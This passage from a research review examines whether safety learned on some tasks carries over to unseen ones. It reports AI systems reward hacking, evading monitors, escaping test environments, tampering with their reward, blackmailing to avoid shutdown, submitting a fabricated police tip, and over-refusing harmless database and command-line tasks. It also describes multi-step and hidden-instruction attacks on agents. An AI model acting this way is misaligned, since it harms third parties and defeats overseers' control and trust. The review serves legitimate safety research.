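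A larger constant means that behaviour can change more between two training tasks. If the constant doubles, a learner needs training tasks half as far apart to guarantee the same accuracy. When ten numbers describe a task, halving the spacing takes about 1,000 times as many tasks.

### A theorem about handling risk

The researchers distinguish two notions of safety. Risk avoidance means never entering certain states, which is a hard constraint. Risk handling means responding well when something does go wrong, such as a gust of wind pushing a drone off course. Their theorem covers only risk handling, in a standard model called linear-quadratic control. In one dimension, the model is

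$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+b\,u_t+d\,w_t,$$

where $x$ is the drone's distance from its target, $u$ is the correction it makes and $w$ is the disturbance. The state term $a$ is the share of the distance that remains after a step without any correction, and the input term $b$ is the strength of a correction. Each step has a reward of $-(q\,x^2+r\,u^2)$. The weight $q$ defines the task, and the action-cost term $r$ is the price of effort.

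Both teachers use a correction proportional to the distance, $u=kx$. The unsafe teacher uses the $k$ that maximises the expected reward. The safe teacher uses the $k$ that minimises the worst-case ratio of lost reward to the total squared size of the disturbances.

With several dimensions, $a$, $b$, $r$, $q$ and $k$ become matrices. The theorem states that

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}})\;\ge\;\frac{\alpha^3}{\lVert A\rVert\,\big(2+4\lVert B\rVert^2\lVert R^{-1}\rVert\big)}\;\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}}).$$

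The factor $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 if the direction in which the system settles most slowly is also the one where corrections are strongest and penalised least. The proof divides a lower bound on the safe constant by an upper bound on the unsafe one. It assumes that the system settles quickly by itself and that the matrices let the problem split into separate one-dimensional problems.

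In one dimension $\alpha$ is 1, so the guaranteed ratio is $1/\big(a(2+4b^2/r)\big)$ for positive $a$. The exact ratio is $1+1/a$, which follows from the proof's formula for the safe controller and the standard equation for the unsafe controller.

| State term $a$ | Input term $b$ | Action-cost term $r$ | Ratio the theorem guarantees | Exact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 49 | 101 |
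| 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 6 |

The theorem guarantees only that the ratio is at least 0.83, which doesn't prove a gap because the safe constant could still be the smaller one. There is a gap in this case, but the theorem fails to prove it, mainly because its upper bound on the unsafe constant is nearly six times too high. The researchers also estimated the ratio for random systems with four and eight dimensions. The estimates were consistently above 1, even for systems that violated the theorem's conditions.

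The Lipschitz constant is an imperfect proxy for difficulty, however, because it depends only on the steepest change. With $a=0.2$ and $b=r=1$, the safe teacher's $k$ falls from 0 to −0.2 as $q$ rises from 0 to 0.16, then stays at −0.2, which cancels the remaining distance in one step. The unsafe teacher's $k$ is only about −0.03 at $q=0.16$ and reaches −0.10 at $q=1$. If every task had a weight $q$ between 0.2 and 1, the safe teacher would be easier to copy, because its $k$ would be the same in all of them.

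The gap also depends on what "safe" requires. This safe teacher achieves the best possible worst case in each task separately. A constraint would instead set one limit for all tasks, for example that lost reward may never exceed 1.1 times the total squared disturbance. Such a limit can remove the gap, but does not always do so. With $a=0.2$, $b=1$ and $d=1$, the standard robust controller for the 1.1 limit has exactly the same Lipschitz constant as the unsafe teacher. With $a=0.01$ and $b=0.1$, its constant is still about 100 times the unsafe teacher's.

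### Three students and their teachers

The researchers ran the same comparison in linear-quadratic control, in simulated flight and with a language-model agent. In each case, they trained a student network on a teacher's actions in some tasks and measured how far the student's actions differed from the teacher's in other tasks.

In the flight experiment, a simulated four-rotor drone had two seconds to fly to a given position. The student trained on 30 positions and was tested on 10 new ones. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, which stayed in the same place for every task. Another had trained against an opponent that pushed the drone with a force of up to 20% of its weight.

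The language-model student was Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, a very small model by current standards. It learned how to create and update customer records from the actions of a teacher, GPT-5.2. Training used 24 kinds of task, and testing used 6. The safe version of the teacher was told to follow seven rules, such as warning the user before saving personal data or entering a phone number without ten digits. The student saw the teacher's actions but not the rules.

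| Setting | Teacher | Error on familiar tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-quadratic control | Handles risk | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Linear-quadratic control | Ignores safety | 1.4 | 34 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids risk | 0.6 | 145 |
| Quadcopter | Handles risk | 0.7 | 194 |
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.3 | 25 |
| Customer records | Follows safety rules | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Customer records | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |

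For customer records, the error is the percentage of actions that did not exactly match the teacher's. In the other settings, it is the squared difference between the student's and teacher's actions, divided by the squared size of the teacher's action and multiplied by 10,000. An error of 145 therefore means that the student's action typically differed from the teacher's by about 12%, an error of 194 by about 14%, and an error of 25 by about 5%.

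Poor learning of the training tasks does not explain the gap. In another linear-quadratic test, the student received the teacher's exact controller for each of 64,000 tasks. On these tasks, it fitted the safe controllers better, with an error of 1.2 compared with 13 for the unsafe ones. On unseen tasks, its error was 1,266 for the safe controllers and 14 for the unsafe ones.

### Imitation errors and actual harm

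None of these figures measures accidents. The researchers tested the quadcopter student on states from the teacher's flights, so they measured its individual actions, not where those actions would have taken it. A 12% deviation may be harmless in open air but could cause a crash next to a forbidden cube.

The measure for customer records may also exaggerate the gap. A warning counts as an error if its wording differs from the teacher's, even if it comes at the right moment and says the right thing. The safe demonstrations contained 2,673 actions and the unsafe ones 2,349. The researchers attribute the extra steps, about 12% of the safe teacher's actions, to the safety policy. If the student worded most of its warnings differently in unfamiliar tasks, that alone could account for most of the nine-point gap.

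Missing information is another possible explanation. One rule requires a warning if a due date comes before the start date, and it applies to only one of five types of record. A student that has seen few examples of that rule may not learn it, however simple it is. The quadcopter student likewise had to infer the cubes' positions from the flights it saw. In both cases, a student given this information might have done better on unseen tasks.

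The study covers only imitation, as the researchers acknowledge, so it does not show that agents learning from their own actions have the same difficulty. The researchers conclude that more safety training on a subset of tasks may not be enough and that safety needs fundamentally different approaches. The evidence is too narrow to establish that. It does support their more modest advice to test safety separately on unseen tasks, because neither safe behaviour on familiar tasks nor good performance on unseen ones reliably indicates that an agent will be safe on unseen tasks.

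### Simple rules and complicated behaviour

Even simple limits can make the best behaviour complicated. *Improved Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Barrier Model Predictive Control* (Pfrommer, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller that plans ten steps ahead for a system with two state variables, which can stand for position and speed. Without limits, a single linear formula gives the best action in every state. If both variables must stay between −10 and 10 and the action between −1 and 1, the best controller needs 261 formulas, each for its own region of states. The number of formulas can grow exponentially with more variables or a longer plan.

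This makes the controller hard to imitate, because a learner that misses a border between two regions can become unstable. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore smooth the teacher before the learner copies it. They replace each limit with a penalty that grows towards infinity as the controller approaches it:

$$-\eta\,\log(\text{distance to the limit}).$$

Suppose a controller's ideal force is $x$, its loss is half the squared difference between $x$ and the force it applies, and that force may not exceed 1. The exact solution equals $x$ until it reaches 1, then abruptly stops rising. With $\eta=0.01$, the smoothed controller applies a force of 0.9 when $x$ is 1 and 0.99 when $x$ is 2, so it levels off gradually and stays within the limit. In general, its distance from the exact solution is at most proportional to $\sqrt\eta$. The 261 formulas describe changes of state within one task, so this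 work does not show that smoothing also helps across tasks. It does suggest giving up a little reward for a safe teacher that is easier to copy.

Another option is to transfer the rule and let the agent work out the behaviour for each task. The 25 cubes stay in the same positions for every target, so the map from task to rule has a Lipschitz constant of zero. An agent that knows the cubes' positions and its own dynamics can plan a safe route to a new target. The researchers obtained their linear-quadratic teachers similarly, by solving the control equations for each task, including the unseen ones. The difficulty arose when a network had to predict those solutions from examples. This difficulty applies more directly to a transferred policy or skill, which has to change with the goal, than to a safety critic.

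Language models can know a rule without applying it. In *SAGE-Eval*, a test of 104 simple safety facts in everyday questions, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now old, passed on only 58% of the facts.

### When the agent can read the rule

Reinforcement learning gave more encouraging results when the instructions stated the rules. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on office-like workflows. In one of them, the agent could complete more jobs by exceeding its limit on requests to an outside service. Breaking the rules earned more reward than any permitted strategy. One version of the agent received only the task reward, while another also lost 1 point in any episode where it broke a rule.

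After training on two workflows with limited resources, both versions were tested on 32 new tasks that required them to release finished work. The requirements changed during these tasks, so an earlier test report or approval might no longer be valid. The version trained with the penalty completed 89.1% of its attempts without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the other version. When looser rules in the outside-service workflow permitted extra requests, it used them in 93.8% of attempts, so it had not simply learned to make few requests.

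Transfer to a very different kind of rule was weaker. Shen trained another pair of agents only on repairing and certifying software, then tested them on allocating resources. The penalty reduced the share of attempts with a profitable violation from 45.2% to 27.4%. On the software tasks, the agent trained with the penalty broke no rules in 48 attempts.

Compliance also lagged behind task performance in some of the new workflows. When an approval created new requirements, the agent trained on resource workflows with the penalty did 99.8% of the possible work but completed only 62.5% of attempts without a violation. The comparison is not entirely fair to safety training, because the work may have been easy to begin with. On the 32 release tasks, the model did all of the work even before any of this training.

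Unlike the students in the May study, Shen's agents could read the rules, learned from the consequences of their own actions, and were tested by counting actual violations. Shen did not train an agent by imitation on the same tasks, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed.

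## What the results imply for language-model agents

Shen's agents were language models, so they could read their rules. A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools such as a command line, a database or a web browser. At each step, the model reads the record of the job so far and writes a command. A program then runs the command and adds the result to the record. Nearly all the theory about transferring constraints concerns robots and grids, so its predictions for language-model agents are based on analogy, and experiments have tested only some of them.

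### Backups instead of vases

Suppose an agent has to free space on a company's server. Deleting the backups is the quickest way, but compressing old log files loses no data. Most parts of the robot's problem have a counterpart in this example.

| | Robot crossing a room | Agent freeing disk space |
|---|---|---|
| Cost signal | 1 when the vase breaks | A monitor's verdict that the agent deleted something it should have kept |
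| Failure predictor | Critic that scores a movement | Classifier that reads the record and scores the next command |
| Demonstrations | Paths around the vase | Transcripts of an assistant that asks before deleting |
| Penalty | Points lost per broken vase | Points lost per deletion that the monitor catches |
| Task distribution | Rooms with other goals, floors and vases | Training environments with other requests and tools |

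The correspondence is weakest for the actions. Srinivasan and colleagues' safety critic needs the same actions in both tasks, but a language-model agent may get new tools with every job. The agent's network can accept the new tools' commands because they are all text, but the same text can have different effects in different tools. A new tool therefore changes both the available actions and the dynamics.

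Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how changes to an agent's tools affect its competence. They trained a small model on map queries and calculations, then renamed its tools, changed what familiar tools did or reversed the order in which the tools had to run. Agents got worse whether they had been trained on examples or by reinforcement learning. Those trained on examples relied too much on memorised names. Those trained by reinforcement learning understood the tools better but had trouble recognising their own limits.

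These tests did not measure safety, but an agent that misunderstands a tool cannot foresee the harm it will cause by using it. An agent that does not recognise an impossible task may also keep trying until it breaks a rule. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to confirm that every challenge has a solution, because agents given an unsolvable one often look for other ways to complete it and become more likely to leave the permitted scope.

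Harm is also harder to label. A simulator records every broken vase, but a company may not notice a missing backup until somebody needs it. Developers therefore use monitors, such as other language models that read a record of the agent's actions, but both the monitors and the people who check them make mistakes. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped changing its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could get by cheating. Some flawed environments had stayed in use because reviewers dismissed a monitor's warning as a false alarm.

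A robot's safety critic has its own weights, which the designer can freeze. In a language model, caution and skills normally depend on the same weights, so training that improves one can change the other.

### Constrained training of robot models

The classical approach carries over most directly to vision-language-action models, which are large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SafeVLA, a method that trains such a model as a CMDP with a limit for each kind of safety cost. SafeVLA's designers define unsafe events and provoke them, which supplies the failures that the cost functions need.

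*VLSA* (2025) criticises this approach for treating safety as a soft objective. Nothing enforces the constraint while the robot is working, so safety depends on the network's output. It instead proposes a layer that enforces explicit constraints during operation and needs no training.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) keeps the training but teaches the robot to maximise reward where it can stay safe and to recover near unsafe states. A critic estimates from camera images whether the robot can still stay safe, much like the value function that defines a backward reachable tube. On five benchmarks, it reduced total safety cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. These figures compare training methods, so they do not show how much of either model's safe behaviour would carry over to a new kind of task.

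The critic needs no manual cost labels, because another pretrained model grades the camera images against written criteria. *SafeDojo* (2026) presents a related method in which a video model predicts the results of the robot's actions, and the robot learns from the predicted collision risks. Pretrained models can thus supply some of the missing labels, but the robot won't learn to avoid hazards that these models miss. For example, if the grading model rates pushing a glass lamp towards the edge of a table as safe, the critic will learn to rate it as safe too.

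### When breaking a rule pays

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose some when an imperfect monitor catches a safety violation. Suppose a violation earns $g$ more points than the best permitted solution, the monitor detects it with probability $q$, and the penalty is $P$. Training then favours the violation if

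$$g>qP.$$

If deleting the backups earns 2 extra points, the monitor catches 80% of deletions and the penalty is 5, the agent loses 2 points on average by deleting them. If the deletion earns 6 extra points, the agent gains 2 on average. The fixed correction failed in the same way in the two-path example. The agent can also gain by getting caught less often. If the monitor catches only 30% of deletions, a deletion that earns 2 extra points gains the agent 0.5 on average. This problem does not arise in a CMDP, where the cost function registers every violation.

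Baum argues that more training can make an agent less safe, because it gets better at evading the monitor. It may also learn to treat safety rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what the people who wrote them want. An agent that can tell safety training from ordinary work might learn to follow the rules only during safety training.

The agent in the two-path example took the unsafe path because it re-optimised its behaviour under the new reward. A deployed language model usually has fixed weights, so giving it a task with a stronger incentive to act unsafely does not lead to new optimisation. The prediction that a large enough reward outweighs a penalty therefore applies directly to further training, but only by analogy to deployment.

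There is fairly strong evidence that misbehaviour learned in training can carry over to other tasks. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training environments in which cheating could earn reward. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward function. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations. The cheating model still appeared well behaved in tests without a clear grader, which fits the idea that caution can depend on context.

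Training with rewards and penalties can also teach a model only to appear well behaved. While Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview, the model exploited a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising detected cheating can teach a model to cheat undetected. They instead confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of weights and delete those weights after training. In small models with simple monitors, this also prevented cheating that the monitors could not detect.

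The closest evidence on new tasks is Shen's experiment, where a penalty learned on software work reduced profitable violations in resource allocation, but many remained. A direct test would keep the safety training fixed and raise the reward for a violation step by step, as Yue and colleagues did in their grid. No such test seems to have been published for language-model agents.

### From file-system tasks to eight other tools

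Learned refusals can transfer well between tools. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a defence called ReDiR on 55 harmful tasks in a file system and tested it on 295 tasks in eight other domains, including databases, a command line and online shops. Attacks on the defended agents succeeded no more than 13.3% of the time in any of the eight domains.

The attacks spread a harmful request over several harmless-looking steps. For example, a user asks for a function that returns a deletion command, then for one that returns the name of the top folder, and finally asks the agent to combine and run them. Many models would refuse the whole request if they saw it in one sentence, and ReDiR uses this in its training:

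1. It takes the record of an attack up to the final request, before any harm has occurred.
2. It shows the same model the whole objective in plain words and keeps a response that safely ends the task.
3. It trains an added encoder to condense the original record into eight vectors. With these vectors added to its input, the unchanged model should give the safe response to the scattered version too.

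Another term in the training objective keeps the model's output on harmless tasks close to what it was before. When the agent is running, the encoder rereads the record before every action.

The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. MAGE is a competing defence, trained on the same 55 tasks, in which a second model records possible risks and evaluates each action before the agent takes it. The last column comes from AgentDojo, a different test that hides the harmful instruction in data returned by a tool.

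| Model | Defence | Eight unseen domains | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | 59.0% | 20.7% |
| | MAGE | 25.4% | 1.2% |
| | ReDiR | 6.1% | 13.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B | None | 41.0% | 17.1% |
| | MAGE | 15.9% | 1.1% |
| | ReDiR | 0.0% | 11.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | None | 63.4% | 4.1% |
| | MAGE | 33.6% | 0.5% |
| | ReDiR | 6.8% | 3.5% |

ReDiR transferred much better to new tools than to a new kind of attack. MAGE stopped nearly all the hidden instructions, but it also made the agent less successful at ordinary tasks. With Qwen, for example, success on ordinary AgentDojo tasks fell from 83.5% to 69.1%.

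These tests measure whether an agent refuses to help a malicious user or follow a planted instruction. Anthropic distinguishes harmful compliance, in which a model carries out a harmful request, from agentic misalignment, in which it acts on motives of its own. An agent that carelessly deletes backups fits neither description well, and the results do not show whether ReDiR would prevent such accidents.

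The difference matters because stopping is the right response to every attack in the main test, whatever the tool. In the terms of the May 2026 study of safe and careless teachers, safe behaviour here hardly changes from task to task, so it should be easy to generalise. But avoiding an accident while still completing the job may require a different action for each tool, such as copying a database before changing it or checking the address before sending an email.

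Stopping before a harmful action generalised well to other tasks only when the model learned from its own responses. Dai and colleagues tested Qwen at the point just before it would carry out a harmful request. After training on its own responses, it stopped in 94% of cases from the training data and 95% of cases from other tasks, compared with 84% and 67% after training on responses from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Developers who copy safe behaviour from a different model may therefore get less transfer to other tasks than results on the training data suggest.

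### Variety and false refusals

In the maze experiment, a learner given demonstrations of one task inferred walls that did not exist, and demonstrations of ten tasks removed most of them. By analogy, an agent that has only seen examples of wrong deletions might refuse to delete anything. Practice on tasks that require deleting duplicate files should make this refusal less broad.

MAGE shows that refusals can become too broad in new domains. It refused none of 20 harmless file-system tasks, the domain it had trained on, but it refused 3 of 10 database tasks and 2 of 10 command-line tasks. ReDiR refused none of the 50 harmless tasks in four domains, although it trained on the same 55 harmful tasks. (With 50 tasks, a true refusal rate of 6% would produce no refusals about one time in 20.) ReDiR's training on harmless behaviour may explain the difference, in which case varying the training domains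 is not the only remedy. Nobody seems to have tested the prediction by varying the number of training domains and counting false refusals.

There is better evidence that variety reduces missed dangers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) added tool descriptions to safety-training conversations and made the system prompts more varied. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were of no use for them. The changes still substantially reduced misbehaviour in tests where the model had to act through tools.

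But more varied training may also favour the wrong general habit. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for how reinforcement learning makes a model's traits more or less common. It predicts that with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what earns reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model. Suppose there is enough computation for 10,000 practice runs. In a single environment, all of them can reinforce a trick that works only there. If the runs are spread evenly over 100 environments, only 100 can reinforce each such trick, while all 10,000 can still reinforce a habit of studying the grader.

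Caution is also a general strategy, so the same reasoning suggests that training in varied environments would strengthen it if violations reliably reduced reward in all of them. If monitors miss many violations, this variety could instead strengthen the habit of looking for violations that go undetected. These are inferences, and even the general effect of reinforcement learning is uncertain. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models became more inclined to please their grader as training went on, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find this effect in the open model Olmo 3.

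### Caution after further training

Experiments on robots suggest that an agent becomes less cautious if it keeps learning without reminders of old hazards. This does not always happen with language models. Kutasov and colleagues improved a model's behaviour with better safety examples and with documents about how an AI should behave. The gains did not shrink during the reinforcement learning that followed, and alignment continued to improve. One possible reason is that Anthropic's reinforcement learning normally includes safety tasks, which would work like the stored examples that keep a robot's critic accurate.

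Later training can greatly reduce a model's caution by rewarding the opposite behavior, as it did with Anthropic's model, which was rewarded for cheating in 80 exploitable environments. This differs from forgetting, where a robot loses its caution about the vase because nothing in its new data concerns the vase. For developers, checking what later training rewards therefore matters at least as much as repeating old safety lessons. Anthropic also reports that safety-training environments can substantially reduce the cheating.

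Developers can undo damage if they notice it early. In February 2026, Anthropic threw away three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic then resumed training from a saved version that had not learned this habit.

Another option is to keep caution in a separate module, as with a robot's frozen critic. ReDiR does this, but the module has to match the model it protects. With an encoder built on a smaller Qwen model, attack success on a set of 30 harmful tasks rose from 0% to 16.7%, and the agent refused 5% of harmless tasks. An encoder might also become less accurate if the model it was fitted to is trained further, but this is a guess, because the test used a smaller model, not a further-trained one.

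### Hazards missing from the training data

Kutasov and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that language models miss dangers their safety training does not cover. Anthropic's safety training for its Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, which had been enough for chatbots. But in fictional tests where the models acted through tools, they sometimes did serious harm, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered whether other parts of the training had encouraged this and concluded that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible.

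They then tried to close the gap by training the model on examples that closely resembled the tests. About 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted a similar temptation lowered the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. But this did not make the model safe in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such examples, almost never used blackmail in the test, yet it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations far from its training.

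Written rules can fail to prevent a harm they don't list, as an incident with Claude Haiku 4.5 shows. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, 2026, the model was performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, about an unsolved homicide, had a form for tips to the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model invented a sighting of a suspect and submitted it. The police system marked the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it.

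The missing rule is only part of the explanation. A person with the same instructions would probably have recognised that a false murder tip is harmful, and a language model can usually explain why. The model either did not connect that knowledge with filling in a form or did not treat the form as real. A single incident cannot show which of these happened, or how common such mistakes are.

Testing before release has the same coverage problem as training. Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that its audits had given no warning of misalignment as severe as that in its cybersecurity incidents. It has since added tests for such behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted scope.

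### Concepts from pretraining and rules in words

Language models also have the advantage of prior knowledge. A gridworld robot that has never encountered a glass lamp has no reason to protect it, whereas a language model has learned about fragile objects, backups and false testimony from text before its safety training begins. That training may only need to make the model apply what it knows. ReDiR's training works this way, since it uses the model's own response to the plain request.

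Kutasov and colleagues give stronger evidence. They trained a model on conversations in which an assistant gave careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. The assistant used no tools and faced no temptation itself, but 3 million tokens of these conversations improved the model's behaviour in the tool-use tests as much as 85 million tokens of examples resembling those tests. The model also did better in a broader assessment. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AIs that behave well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

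OpenAI has reported broad improvements from reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one open model, including better behaviour in domains outside the training data. They found much weaker effects on other models. They suspect that their training data were not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

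Pretraining gives a model bad examples as well as good concepts. Kutasov and colleagues propose that in situations safety training doesn't cover, a model falls back on expectations about how an AI behaves, which may come partly from science fiction. In one of their tests, Claude misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name. Its knowledge about harm was presumably the same under either name, so that knowledge alone did not determine how it acted.

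The other advantage is that people can state a constraint in words. A robot needs a cost function or demonstrations to learn that it must not touch the vase, but a language-model agent can receive a new rule with the job. Shen's agents used this ability to follow looser limits in some tasks and stricter ones in others. The agent still has to work out which actions break the rule for each tool. The rule also gives the agent no incentive to comply, which is why Shen's training penalty made a difference even though both versions of the agent could read the same rules.

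The wording also matters. In three incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026, Claude models gained access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told explicitly that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake in an outside organisation's test environment had left the connection open. Anthropic's preliminary analysis suggests that the models may have interpreted signs of a real network in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. Their situation resembles that of the car whose prior excluded its true stopping distance.

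Anthropic now recommends the instruction "You should not access the internet" over the claim "You do not have internet access". The claim describes the environment's dynamics and becomes false if someone misconfigures the network, while the instruction is a constraint that still applies. Anthropic reports no experiment comparing the two wordings.
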